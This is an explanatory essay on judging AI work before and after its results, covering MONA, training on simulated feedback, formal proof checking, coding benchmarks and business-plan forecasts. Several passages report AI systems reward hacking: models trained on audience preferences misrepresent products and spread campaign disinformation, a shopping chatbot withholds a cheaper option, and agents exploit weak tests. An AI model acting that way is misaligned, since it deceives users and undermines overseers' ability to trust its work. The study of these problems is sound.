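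The trained models usually beat the originals, with win rates up to 7.5 percentage points above an even split. El and Zou then used GPT-4o to look for harmful content. The table gives the percentage of messages with each problem before and after training with the audience's comments.

| Problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresented products | 0.9 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
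| Populist campaign rhetoric | 26.7 | 29.9 | 23.0 | 25.0 |
| Campaign disinformation | 5.7 | 7.2 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| Posts that encourage harmful behaviour | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Disinformation in posts | 1.7 | 4.8 | 7.8 | 5.5 |

The models' behavior got worse in nine of the ten comparisons, even though they had instructions to stay truthful. The paper mostly reports relative changes, which make the effects sound larger than they are. Llama misrepresented products 14 percent more often, which amounts to about three more pitches out of 1,024. The abstract also pairs this rise with a 6.3 percent gain in sales, but according to the paper's tables, the two figures come from different training methods.

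El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described by age, income and similar facts instead of by biographies. Misrepresentation in sales and populist rhetoric rose again, by 18 and 19 percent on average. But campaign disinformation didn't change on average, and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly. The findings on misrepresentation and populism are therefore more robust than the one on disinformation.

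The trained Llama model's product descriptions were also more persuasive to people. Human raters preferred them in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56 percent, which is close to the gain in simulation. But these raters, like the simulated customers, never received the product. El and Zou suggest that real users might punish invented claims, which would weaken the effect.

### Why simulated results helped in one case and hurt in another

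In both the frozen decision-maker experiment and the shopping simulation, a model writes a text, a simulated reader makes a decision after reading it, and the result of that decision affects the reward. Simulated results alone therefore can't explain why one experiment brought back unwanted behaviour and the other reduced it.

One possible explanation is that the experiments measured different kinds of result. The loan task rewarded decisions that matched a label, and the label always matched nationality. The researchers wanted decisions that ignored nationality, so the labels rewarded the wrong behaviour. If the labels had depended on cash flow alone, the model would have gained nothing by making decisions depend on nationality, even with the frozen decision-maker in place. In the shopping task, the simulated result was whether the item had the feature the customer asked for, which is close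 to what the customer wanted. If the simulated result had been the shop's profit, training would have favoured steering customers to the most expensive television.

Farquhar and colleagues support this explanation with an imagined overseer who asks a prediction market how well a loan summary will do. The traders notice that the summary will lead to decisions based on nationality, so they predict a high reward but don't mention the reason. The overseer approves the summary, and the hack returns even though nobody has observed or simulated a result. An accurate forecast of the wrong measure is as harmful as the measured result. The example also suggests that MONA worked in the loan task partly because the judge of the summary wasn't trying to predict the label.

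The other explanation concerns how a text can affect its own score. A shopping chatbot's advice can change what the customer believes about an item, which item they buy, and what they know about the alternatives. Simulated results keep false beliefs about the item from affecting the score, because the customer learns the truth about it before rating the advice. With partial hindsight, the chatbot can still affect the score through what the customer knows about the alternatives, and in the dishwasher case it withheld a cheaper option. The purchase itself has to keep affecting the score, since advice, like a business plan, works only through what people do.

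| Experiment | What the training rewarded | Did the measure match the goal? | What the text could still influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans with a frozen decision-maker | Decisions that matched a biased label | No | The decision |
| Shopping, immediate ratings | Satisfaction before the item arrived | No | Beliefs about every item, and the purchase |
| Shopping, partial hindsight | Satisfaction after learning about the item | Mostly | The purchase, and beliefs about the other items |
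| El and Zou's sales pitches | Being the preferred pitch | No | Beliefs about the product, and the choice |

The measure explains most of the difference. In all four rows the text could influence a reader's decision, but behaviour clearly improved only in the one where the measure roughly matched the goal. The open routes explain why that improvement was only partial. A cleaner test would repeat the loan experiment with fair labels and the shopping experiment with the shop's profit as the result. If the measure explains the difference, fair labels should remove the problem in the loan experiment, and using profit should create one in the shopping experiment.

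The two teams disagree less about single answers than it seems. Under Theorem 3.1, a MONA agent still has an incentive to influence the overseer's opinion, and training on such an incentive can produce false claims like those about televisions. Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA can't prevent this. They would address it with other methods that help people judge AI work, and they consider hindsight feedback too risky for systems much more capable than people.

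Their real disagreement is about what happens as simulators improve. Liang and colleagues expect their method to improve too, while Farquhar and colleagues expect feedback from results to reward strategies that nobody understands. For a business plan, who is right depends on what the rater sees of the simulation. Suppose a plan relies on bribing an official. If the rater sees only the profits after five years, a better simulator will make the rating reflect the bribe's benefits more fully. If the rater also sees how the firm made the money, a better simulator makes the bribe easier to catch. A five-year simulation contains far more events than anyone could read, so somebody must choose which ones to show, and they need a separate standard of what matters to do so.

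### Larger deliverables and more capable systems

MONA protects against schemes that span several steps, but a business plan is normally submitted as one deliverable. If the whole plan counts as one step, every trick inside it is a single-step hack, which MONA doesn't address. MONA would still remove any reason to write this year's plan so that next year's is easier to score. To get more protection, the overseer would have to approve the plan piece by piece. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately, but they don't know how small that would be for a very capable system.

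In the language tasks, the models had little room to surprise their overseers. The loan and programming tasks had two steps each, and the researchers knew in advance which hack to look for and how to detect it. They could check the programs with held-back tests and the loan decisions by swapping the nationality on an application. An overseer of a long research project would have neither check and might not notice a hack.

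Results from small models could also mislead in either direction. A chatbot based on Llama-2-7B told crude lies about screen resolution. A more capable chatbot might have learned better habits of honesty before this training began, or it might find true but misleading statements that a simulation of the purchase would not expose. Capable systems may also have aims from other parts of their training. MONA removes one incentive for long schemes, but an agent that already aimed to carry one out could still do so.

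The experiments provide the least evidence about how much performance MONA loses. The researchers chose a programming task whose reward was so easy to exploit that MONA's short horizon produced better programs as well as more honest tests. When results are a good measure, as in Go, ordinary training can discover excellent strategies that MONA would miss. Farquhar and colleagues expected such losses and advised against using MONA on the systems of 2025, because they thought developers could still detect and correct reward hacking in those systems.

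## Tests that accept AI work on sight

For some kinds of work, people or programs can already evaluate the whole deliverable before anyone uses it, so an overseer doesn't need to approve it piece by piece. A computer program can check a mathematical proof, software projects run tests on new code, and professionals compare an AI's reports and spreadsheets with work by people. These evaluations require different amounts of guessing about later events, from none for checking a proof to quite a lot for deciding whether a client would accept a design.

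### Checking a proof

Lean is a programming language in which a mathematician or an AI can write a theorem and its proof. A small core program then checks, using only the text, that every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps.

In November 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, and the disproof passed Lean's checks. Kalai's *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (2026) places it among major AI-driven results in all areas of mathematics. As Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, the problem concerns the number of edges needed to get from one corner of a polyhedron to another. A cube has 6 faces in 3 dimensions, and its opposite corners are 3 edges apart. Hirsch asked whether the distance is always at most $n - d$ for a polyhedron with $n$ faces in $d$ dimensions. Francisco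 Santos found a counterexample in 2010, with a distance of $1.05(n-d)$. Researchers then asked whether any polynomial in $n$ and $d$ could serve as a limit, and the new result shows that none can.

The question had practical interest because the simplex method, which companies use to plan production and deliveries, moves from corner to corner in this way. But the disproof would be just as valid if companies stopped using the method.

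Lean checks a proof against the statement typed into it, which may differ from the theorem in the accompanying paper. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem says that $a^n + b^n$ never equals $c^n$ for positive whole numbers when $n$ is at least 3. A careless author might state it for all "natural numbers", which in Lean include 0. The statement is then false, since $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$, but Lean still compiles it.

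That mistake would show up as soon as someone tried to prove the statement. A statement that is accidentally too weak is more troublesome, because it may have a valid proof. This happened with OpenAI's proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), written by a committee of five experts, reports that the formal theorem OpenAI first offered was slightly too weak to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the submission passed them. An earlier statement by Douglas and colleagues says the work was mainly comparing the definitions in the Lean code with the standard ones in physics and mathematics.

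Such comparisons can be long. The AI company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the building blocks of finite symmetry groups. The file that states the theorem draws on more than 250,000 lines of AI-generated code, of which about 5,600 contain the relevant definitions. Xena had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of all the more exotic groups, and considered the proof's existence the best evidence that the statement was right. This is reasonable evidence, because a mistake in one group's definition would probably leave a gap in the list and make the theorem false.

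In other cases, anyone who looks can see the difference. OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers in October 2026. Of the 290 results that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem from 1960, but its headline Lean theorem is a corollary from the paper's fifth section, and OpenAI had never claimed otherwise.

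People therefore still have to compare two statements after the computer has finished. This requires expertise but no forecast of the work's consequences, so correctness remains a standard for the output itself even when a human has to apply part of it.

### Whether a correct proof is a good one

*A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, which Tao published in September 2026, contains a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. The medallists accept that AI can solve major problems, but they describe solving problems as "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding and insight. In the past, anyone who solved a famous problem had almost certainly found new methods, which other mathematicians then discussed and simplified until they could appear in a textbook. The medallists fear that AI companies are producing solutions too quickly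 for anyone to do this later work. Solving a famous problem, like meeting a checklist for business plans, was a reliable measure only because of how people used to produce the work.

Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, writes that AI solutions may be correct and contain important new ideas, but are often cryptic, poorly motivated and full of needless calculation. Cohn also gives a human example, Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture. Even if the proof is valid, other mathematicians have not been able to understand it fully, so it has had little of the influence that such a proof should have. By contrast, Maryna Viazovska's solution to a problem that Cohn had worked on for years opened up new research for many people, including Cohn.

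These examples show that mathematicians want more from a proof than correctness. They don't show that correctness depends on consequences, since Cohn can suppose that Mochizuki's proof is valid while describing its lack of influence. But if a proof is also meant to help people understand, whoever judges it has to consider its readers. An editor who calls a proof illuminating is predicting that readers will learn from it, and how much they learn may depend on their training.

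A judge could look for signs of clarity in the text, such as short lemmas or an explanation before each calculation. Training an AI on those signs might well produce more readable proofs, but it could also produce fluent introductions to arguments that are still impossible to follow.

Some of the medallists' concerns have nothing to do with the text of the proof. They worry about students, who develop their skills by working on open problems, and about whether earlier authors get credit. A clearly written AI proof would answer Cohn's complaint about readability and still take a good problem away from a student. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026) gives an example of what might be lost. At about 11, Gowers tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem by repeatedly taking differences, starting with those between successive cubes, and found that they eventually become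 constant. The attempt failed, but it later made polynomials much easier to understand. No judge could find that benefit by examining a finished proof, because it came from trying to write one.

Gowers agrees that mathematics faces a crisis but rejects the declaration's ranking of aims. Some mathematicians mainly want to solve problems and see understanding as the means, while others mainly want understanding and solve problems to get it. Gowers thinks it has been good to have both. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, raises a different objection in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). He accepts that the value of mathematics lies in understanding but argues that what counts as understanding has changed before, as when computers began to assist with proofs.

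If Gowers is right, the medallists have described one legitimate purpose of proofs, not the only one. A company that only needs to know whether an algorithm always terminates may be satisfied with a proof that nobody can read. That proof can be excellent for the company and nearly worthless to a graduate student, even though it passes the same check for both.

### Passing the tests and getting merged

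Software engineers have long checked their work with unit tests, which are short programs that run one piece of code on a chosen input and compare the result with the right answer. To test a sorting function, for example, an engineer might give it the list 3, 1, 2 and check that it returns 1, 2, 3. The engineer can run this test without knowing who will use the function. But the test covers only the inputs somebody thought to include, whereas a proof can cover every possible list.

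SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark for AI coding, consists of 500 real problems from 12 open-source projects. Epoch AI explains that the model receives a description of the problem and the project's code from before the fix, then writes a patch (a set of changes to the code). The benchmark then runs two groups of tests, all of which should pass. The first group failed before the original fix, so passing shows that the patch solved the problem. The second group already passed before the fix, so passing again shows that the patch did not break anything the tests cover.

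Tests can reject good work or accept bad work. OpenAI points out that the tests in open-source projects are often too strict to judge AI work, because a developer wrote them to confirm one particular change. A patch that solves the problem another way may fail. Bad patches that pass are harder to detect from the scores alone.

METR (2026), a research organization that measures AI capabilities, looked for this second error by asking maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, to review AI-written patches. Four active maintainers of three projects in the benchmark reviewed 296 of these patches, nearly all of which had passed the tests. The patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025 and addressed 95 problems. The maintainers said whether they would merge each patch, and if not, why. They also reviewed 47 patches that people had written and the projects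 had merged. Nobody told them which patches came from an AI.

The maintainers would have merged only 68 percent of the human patches, even though the projects had already accepted them, which shows how much such decisions vary between reviewers and occasions. To account for this, METR divided each AI model's merge rate by 0.68, so a model with a rate of 34 percent gets an adjusted score of 50 percent.

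| | Before the adjustment | After the adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between passing the tests and getting merged | 34.9 percentage points | 24.2 percentage points |
| Growth of the gap per year | 15.5 points | 9.6 points |

Even after the adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed. The gap appeared in all three projects. Its growth is much less certain. When METR included only models that were the best available at their release, its estimate of that growth fell to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1.

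The adjustment treats rejections of human patches as noise. If the maintainers had found real faults that their projects once overlooked, the adjusted figures would overstate the AI models' performance. But the models had a single attempt, while a human developer would normally read the reviewer's comments and try again. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems, and models newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5, the most recent in the study, might do better anyway. The results are therefore better evidence about the tests than about what AI can do now.

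An earlier and smaller METR comparison covered 18 tasks and one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The model passed the projects' tests on 38 percent of its attempts, but METR's reviewers found none of the patches they examined ready to merge. The tasks were much larger, with the average human solution changing more than 500 lines, compared with about 17 in the later study. The two studies' rates aren't comparable, but in both, passing the tests was a poor guide to whether a patch was finished.

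The maintainers' reasons show what the tests had missed. Some patches didn't fix the reported problem, and some broke other parts of the project. In principle, more tests could have caught these faults without a forecast. Other patches worked but had poor code quality, for example because they were wordy or ignored the project's conventions.

Code quality is harder to classify. A computer can check whether code follows a naming convention, but maintainers care about such conventions because somebody will have to read and change the code later. Suppose a patch fixes a calendar error by adding a special rule for February. It passes every test, but a maintainer might still reject it because the next developer to change the calendar will probably overlook the rule. The maintainer is judging the patch partly by predicting how another person will work with it.

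Merging is an actual result in a sense, since a real project either accepts a patch or doesn't. But the merges in METR's study were hypothetical, and even a real merge happens before users have run the new version. A decision to merge means that an experienced judge found the patch convincing, but the judge may still be wrong about how it will perform.

### Choosing between finished pieces of professional work

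Most professional work has neither a proof checker nor a set of unit tests. OpenAI introduced GDPval in 2025 to measure how well AI does such work. It took the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy and chose the occupations in each that pay the most in total wages and consist mainly of work on a computer. The 44 occupations include accountants, nurses, lawyers and engineers. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task includes a request, often some reference files, and a deliverable by a human expert. The deliverable might be a nurse's care plan or an engineer's design.

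Other professionals from the same occupation then compare the AI's deliverable with the human one, without knowing which is which, and say whether one is better or they are equally good. The main score is the share of comparisons in which the AI's work wins or ties. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest score at launch, just under 48 percent. In March 2026 OpenAI reported 83 percent for GPT-5.4.

The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released in October 2025, tests AI agents on 240 paid projects that freelancers had already completed in areas such as architecture, animation, game development and data analysis. For each project, the freelancer supplied the client's brief, the input files and the finished work. Evaluators compare the AI's deliverable with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. At launch, the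 best agent, Manus, met this standard on 2.5 percent of the projects.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the tasks | Experienced professionals, based on their own work | Past jobs by freelancers |
| Average time a person needs | About 7 hours | About 29 hours |
| Judge | A professional from the same occupation | Evaluators with the brief and the freelancer's work |
| Question | Which deliverable is better, or are they equal? | Would a reasonable client accept the AI's work? |
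| Best score at launch | 47.6% | 2.5% |

The tasks differ too much to attribute the gap between the launch scores to the questions, although a paying client may be more demanding than a colleague. Many GDPval tasks end in a document or spreadsheet, while the freelance projects include three-dimensional models and videos, which the agents of 2025 handled badly. Some of their failures were faults a judge can see at once, such as files that would not open or videos much shorter than the brief required.

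Human experts agreed with each other about 71 percent of the time on GDPval, and evaluators agreed about 94 percent of the time on the Remote Labor Index. But two evaluators who each accepted 2.5 percent of the projects at random would agree 95 percent of the time, because both would reject nearly everything. The 94 percent figure is therefore weak evidence of how evaluators will treat borderline work, which will matter more as agents improve.

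### Forecasts inside instructions and rubrics

Judges in both benchmarks evaluate work without seeing its results. No patient receives the nurse's care plan, and nobody builds a house from the architect's drawings. But the instructions leave judges free to consider how the patient would fare or how the house would turn out, and a conscientious judge probably will. A nurse who prefers one care plan because it is safer has predicted what would happen to a patient under each plan.

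OpenAI made one such prediction explicit when it asked experts to rate the severity of GPT-5's failures on GDPval. The worst category covered work that would be catastrophic if used, such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud, and about 3 percent of the failures fell into it. The experts had to imagine the deliverable in use, because a wrong diagnosis does harm only if someone acts on it.

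Developers often try to make such judgments more uniform with a rubric, a list of criteria that earn separate points. The criteria can require very different things of the judge. Suppose an AI has to prepare a plan for a bakery that wants to open a second shop. The following criteria are invented, but each is of a familiar type.

| Criterion | What the judge must do |
|---|---|
| The plan includes a cash-flow table for 24 months | Look for the table |
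| The monthly figures add up to the stated totals | Do the sums |
| The rent matches the lease in the reference files | Compare two documents |
| The plan covers the main risks | Decide which events are likely and would do serious damage |
| The staffing is realistic | Predict whether that many people could run the shop |
| The summary is persuasive | Predict how a lender would react |
| The owner would accept the plan without major changes | Predict the owner's decision |

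The first three criteria concern the plan and the files that came with it. The criterion about risks is phrased the same way, and a judge can mark it in a few seconds, but a "main" risk is roughly one that is likely and costly. A judge who expects flour prices to double will therefore mark the plan differently from one who expects them to stay the same.

A designer can replace the criterion with "the plan discusses rent, flour prices and staff illness". The designer then forecasts the risks before grading begins, as a committee does when it writes a fire code. But a plan can mention all three risks and handle them badly, and the main danger may be one the criterion omits, such as a supermarket about to open next door.

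The last two criteria require the evaluator to predict people's reactions rather than the shop's success. "Would the client accept this?" is easier to answer than a question about profits in five years, because the client decides soon after delivery. But the client usually has to judge the plan before opening the shop. The evaluator is then predicting another person's prediction, and work that misleads the client can score well. Liang and colleagues' simulated customers were almost perfectly satisfied with chatbots that had sold them unsuitable televisions, so an evaluator who asked only whether those customers would accept the advice could correctly have answered yes.

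The word "reasonable" in "reasonable client" offers some protection against misleading work. A reasonable client might be one who knows the relevant facts and would refuse a plan with invented sales figures, so the evaluator can mark the plan down even if it would have fooled the actual owner. This test works much like the legal standards for careful professionals and ordinary goods, and it depends just as heavily on what the person applying it knows.

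Using an AI to apply the rubric doesn't remove the forecast. OpenAI built an automatic grader for GDPval that agreed with human experts about 66 percent of the time, slightly less often than the experts agreed with one another. A grader that has learned nurses' preferences has also learned some of their expectations about what will happen to patients, including mistaken ones.

The benchmarks show that people can specify much useful work well enough for a judge to compare deliverables before anyone uses them. This is encouraging for proposals to train AI on its work alone. But the designers chose tasks that already had a clear request and a deliverable suitable for comparison. Somebody had already decided that the bakery needed a plan for a second shop, when it might have done better to raise its prices. Cohn makes a similar point about mathematics, where outsiders often don't ask the question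 whose answer would help most. Checking the answer can't reveal that a different question would have been more useful, and only later results can show how often the work that experts prefer also succeeds.

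## Field studies comparing early judgments with later results

When an expert prefers one business plan to another, the preference usually includes a forecast that researchers can check later. Economists have followed the entrants in business plan competitions in Nigeria and Ghana for two or three years. Computer scientists have paid people to carry out research ideas that other experts had judged only by reading them. Drug companies make a similar comparison whenever they test a promising molecule in patients. The early judgments were poor predictors in most of these cases. The judges may have been unable to tell good work from bad, but there are other possible reasons.

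### Nigeria's national competition

In 2011 Nigeria held a business plan competition called YouWiN! for people aged 40 or younger who wanted to start or expand a firm. It drew 23,844 applications. The organisers offered the best 6,000 applicants a four-day course and then received 4,517 plans, which averaged 13,000 words plus spreadsheets. The 1,200 winners received grants averaging almost \$50,000.

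The accounting firm PwC and a sister unit of Lagos Business School each chose ten judges who knew Nigerian business well. The judges practised on sample plans, then spent 30 to 45 minutes on each entry without knowing who wrote it. They marked each plan on ten criteria, including the owner's management skills, the market, the finances and the likely number of jobs, with a final mark for the overall chance of success. The judges were therefore scoring the plans largely on their predicted effects.

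McKenzie and Sansone, in *Predicting Entrepreneurial Success is Hard*, compared the scores with the outcomes of about 2,100 of the firms three years later. They analysed winners and non-winners separately because the grants helped firms survive and grow.

| | Winners | Non-winners |
|---|---|---|
| Range of scores, out of 100 | 30 to 91 | 2 to 73 |
| Still or newly in business after three years | 93.6% | 58.4% |
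| Did higher scores go with survival, sales or profits? | No | No |
| Did higher scores go with more jobs? | Slightly | No |

Among non-winners, firms with higher scores did very slightly worse on all four measures, though the differences were small enough to be due to chance. Among winners, the scores explained about 2 percent of the variation in jobs, and that link weakened once McKenzie and Sansone accounted for the larger grants that higher-scoring plans had received.

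The firms' results varied widely, so the judges had something to predict. Among the winners still in business, a firm at the 90th percentile of profit earned about 100 times as much as one at the 10th.

Other methods did somewhat better than the judges, but not well. Guessing that every non-winner would be in business after three years would have been right 58.8 percent of the time, and the judges' scores did not improve on this. A short abstract reasoning test, in which the owner completes patterns, raised the figure to 67.1 percent. Machine learning programs with access to 566 facts about each applicant reached 60 to 66 percent.

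The judges may have had some skill at finding the very best firms. Picking the tenth of firms with the highest scores would have found 13 to 16 percent of those that ended up in the top tenth, compared with 10 percent for a random pick. A hypothetical investor who backed the judges' favourites among the non-winners would have earned twice the profit of one who chose at random. Among the winners, the same strategy would have earned less than choosing at random, but both profit figures are very uncertain.

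McKenzie and Sansone considered several explanations for the judges' poor predictions. The organisers had asked the judges which firms would succeed, not which would gain most from a grant, so a different goal doesn't explain the result. The judges couldn't see an owner's age or sex, but statistical models without that information still predicted success better. There was also no evidence that the judges could recognise even the worst plans.

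Inconsistent marking is harder to rule out. A separate team re-marked 204 of the plans, and its average was within 0.4 points of the original. This shows the first judges were not too generous or too harsh overall, but two judges can have the same average and still disagree about every plan.

### Judges who met the owners

A smaller competition in Ghana gave judges more information. Fafchamps and Woodruff, who describe it in *Identifying Gazelles* (2016), organised it in 2010 for existing firms with 2 to 20 employees. Of 335 applicants, 140 wrote a plan of six to eight pages and defended it for half an hour before three or four business owners and consultants. Each judge then rated the firm's potential for growth from 0 to 100.

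The judges often disagreed. For a typical firm, the highest and lowest ratings were about 1.2 standard deviations apart, after adjustment for each judge's strictness. Even so, their combined rating predicted growth over the next two years. Fafchamps and Woodruff measured growth by combining employees, sales, profits and investment. A firm rated one standard deviation higher grew 0.16 standard deviations more.

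Survey questions about the owner's ability, access to credit and management practices predicted growth slightly better than the panels did, at much lower cost. Adding the panels' ratings to the survey answers explained a further 1.6 percentage points of the variation in growth. The panels also seemed better at spotting weak firms than at choosing among strong ones. When Fafchamps and Woodruff left out the lowest-rated quarter of firms, the ratings no longer clearly predicted growth among the rest.

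The success of the judges in Ghana, who could ask questions, is better evidence that they could assess owners and firms than that they could assess business plans. The panel's rating of a firm's potential had a correlation of only 0.47 with its marks for the written plan. (A correlation of 1 means that two measures rise together in perfect step, and 0 means that there is no such link.) Much of the rating must have come from the owner's performance in the room, or from the business itself, which was nine years old on average. In Nigeria, too, the one mark that predicted all four results among non-winners was for the owner's ability to manage.

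Fafchamps and Woodruff had expected the panels to do worse. They cite the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who concluded that experts tend to forecast well when the outcome is reasonably predictable, they have made many such forecasts, and they quickly find out whether they were right. Weather forecasters meet all three conditions, but a consultant who reads a business plan may never learn what became of the firm.

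### The same advice in different hands

A firm that does well after entering a competition might have done equally well without its plan. To measure the effect of advice, researchers have to compare firms that received it with similar firms that didn't.

Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) studied 640 small business owners in Kenya for *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*. Half of the owners could consult an AI adviser based on GPT-4 through WhatsApp (*How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, MIT Sloan Management Review). Four in five owners had never used a chatbot of this kind. The trial ran from May to November 2023.

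The journal version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports no clear average effect on revenues or profits. But owners whose firms had been doing badly did nearly 10 percent worse with the adviser, while those whose firms had been doing well may have gained more than 15 percent. If the two groups were equal in size, the average gain would be about 2.5 percent, which could easily go undetected in a trial of this size.

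The two groups differed in which advice they acted on, but not noticeably in the questions they asked or the advice they received. In the magazine article, Otis and colleagues attribute the losses to weaker owners following generic or misleading suggestions they lacked the judgment to reject.

Suppose the adviser suggests a discount to attract customers. An owner who makes a large profit on each sale might gain from it, while one who barely covers the cost of each sale would lose money on every extra customer. A judge who reads only the suggestion has to give it the same mark for both owners. A judge who predicts its effect on a typical owner will find little effect and miss both the gain and the loss. To score advice by its effects, the judge has to specify who will use it, including how good they are at ignoring parts of it.

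### Language models as judges of start-ups

AI may already forecast some business outcomes better than people. Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, chose 30 technology projects that were still raising money on Kickstarter, a website where people pay in advance for products. All had launched after the models' training data ended, so no model could have memorised the results. Each model compared every pair of projects in both orders, for a total of 870 comparisons, and predicted which project would raise more money.

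The ranking from the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a correlation of 0.74 with the real one and put about 79 percent of pairs in the right order. Rankings from the human judges, 346 managers and three investors with business degrees, had correlations between 0.04 and 0.45. Neither combining several forecasts nor pairing people with AI beat the best model alone.

With only 30 projects, a measured correlation of 0.74 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.9. A more important limitation is the use of money raised on Kickstarter as the result, because it depends on how many people a pitch persuades before the product exists, and a project can raise a lot of money without ever delivering anything. Like the simulated audience for El and Zou's sales pitches, the backers hadn't tried the product. The models predicted the backers' decisions well, but that doesn't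 show they could predict whether the businesses would succeed.

*VCBench* (Chen, Ternasky and colleagues, 2025) used a result closer to business success. Nine language models read anonymous summaries of the education and careers of 9,000 mostly American founders. The models predicted whose company would be sold or listed on a stock exchange at a value above \$500 million, or would raise more than that from investors.

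In this dataset 9 percent of founders succeeded, but the actual rate for new start-ups is about 1.9 percent. A judge's picks are less reliable when success is rarer. GPT-4o, for example, picked about 131 of the 810 successful founders and 320 of the 8,190 unsuccessful ones, so 29 percent of its picks succeeded. If it made errors at the same rates among 1,000 ordinary founders, it would pick 3 of the 19 who succeeded and 38 of the others, so only about 7 percent of its picks would succeed.

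| Model | Successful founders it picked | Share of picks that succeeded | The same, if 1.9% of founders succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16% | 29% | 7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3% | 59% | 22% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69% | 13% | 3% |

By the same definition, leading venture capital firms succeed with 5.6 percent of their earliest investments. GPT-4o's advantage over them is therefore much smaller than its benchmark score suggests, and *VCBench* warns against applying its scores to the real market. The task was also easier than an investor's because the dataset left out founders whose companies fit neither the definition of success nor that of failure, such as a company sold for \$50 million.

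None of these models used business plans as input. Their scores show that a founder's record helps predict what happens to the company, much as the reasoning test did in Nigeria.

### Research ideas before and after the experiments

The best-controlled comparison involves short proposals for computer science research. In an earlier study, experts rated ideas from an AI system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet above ideas from human researchers. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested whether the AI's ideas would still be rated higher after people had carried out the ideas.

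Forty-three researchers each carried out an idea assigned at random from the topics they preferred. Nineteen of the ideas came from people and 24 from AI. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours each writing code, running experiments and describing the results in a four-page paper. They could change details, such as which dataset to use, but not the central method. Then 58 reviewers, who didn't know where the ideas had come from, scored the finished projects from 1 to 10.

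| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

Scores for the AI's ideas fell much more than scores for the human ideas on every measure. The AI's ideas also had lower final scores, but with so few projects that difference could be chance. The evidence for the fall is stronger because each idea is compared with its own earlier score.

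Part of the explanation is that the first reviewers had to guess how the experiments would turn out, and many assumed success. One wrote of an AI idea that it was "pretty hard to predict" and would make a solid paper if the experiments worked. The later reviewers could see the results, and they also noticed missing comparisons, unsuitable measures and high computing costs that hardly anyone had mentioned at the proposal stage.

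Changes to the plans explain little of why the AI ideas' scores fell more than the human ideas' scores. Six AI ideas called for human evaluation of a model's output, which the researchers replaced with automatic evaluation to save money. When Si and colleagues excluded these six, the AI ideas' scores still fell significantly more.

The fall in novelty scores needs a different explanation, because whether an idea is new depends on earlier papers, and an experiment can't change that. Stricter reviewing in general isn't the cause either, since the human ideas' novelty scores didn't fall. The first reviewers seem to have overrated the novelty of the AI's ideas, which they could in principle have checked when they first read them. A fuller description of the method probably made it easier to see what the idea had in common with existing work.

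The early scores were also poor at ranking ideas from the same source. The correlation between early and later overall scores was −0.09 for AI ideas and 0.16 for human ones. Both figures are very uncertain. For the 24 AI ideas, for example, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere between −0.5 and 0.3.

All the ideas concerned new ways of instructing language models, and the AI that wrote them dates from 2024, so the size of the gap may differ for other topics or AI models. The final scores are also judgments of a short paper, made before anyone had tried to build on the work. Effectiveness is the closest of the four measures to an actual result, because it depends on whether the method beat the alternatives in the experiments.

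Si and colleagues suggest training a model on the results of past projects to predict how effective an idea would be, then using its predictions to reward AI systems that propose ideas. This would save thousands of hours of work, but the systems would be optimizing for the model's predictions and could learn to exploit its errors.

### Predicting which drugs will work

Before a company develops a drug, it usually writes a *target product profile*, which lists the properties the finished medicine should have. It might describe a daily pill for adults with moderate asthma that prevents a third of attacks and rarely causes side effects worse than a headache. The profile resembles an engineer's specification, but a chemist can check few of its lines by examining the molecule, since effects such as preventing attacks depend on what happens in patients.

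Drug companies rely on a series of substitutes, such as how tightly a molecule binds to a protein or whether it helps sick mice. In human trials they often use a *surrogate endpoint*, a quick measurement that stands in for the outcome patients care about. For instance, blood pressure is a surrogate for strokes that might not happen for years.

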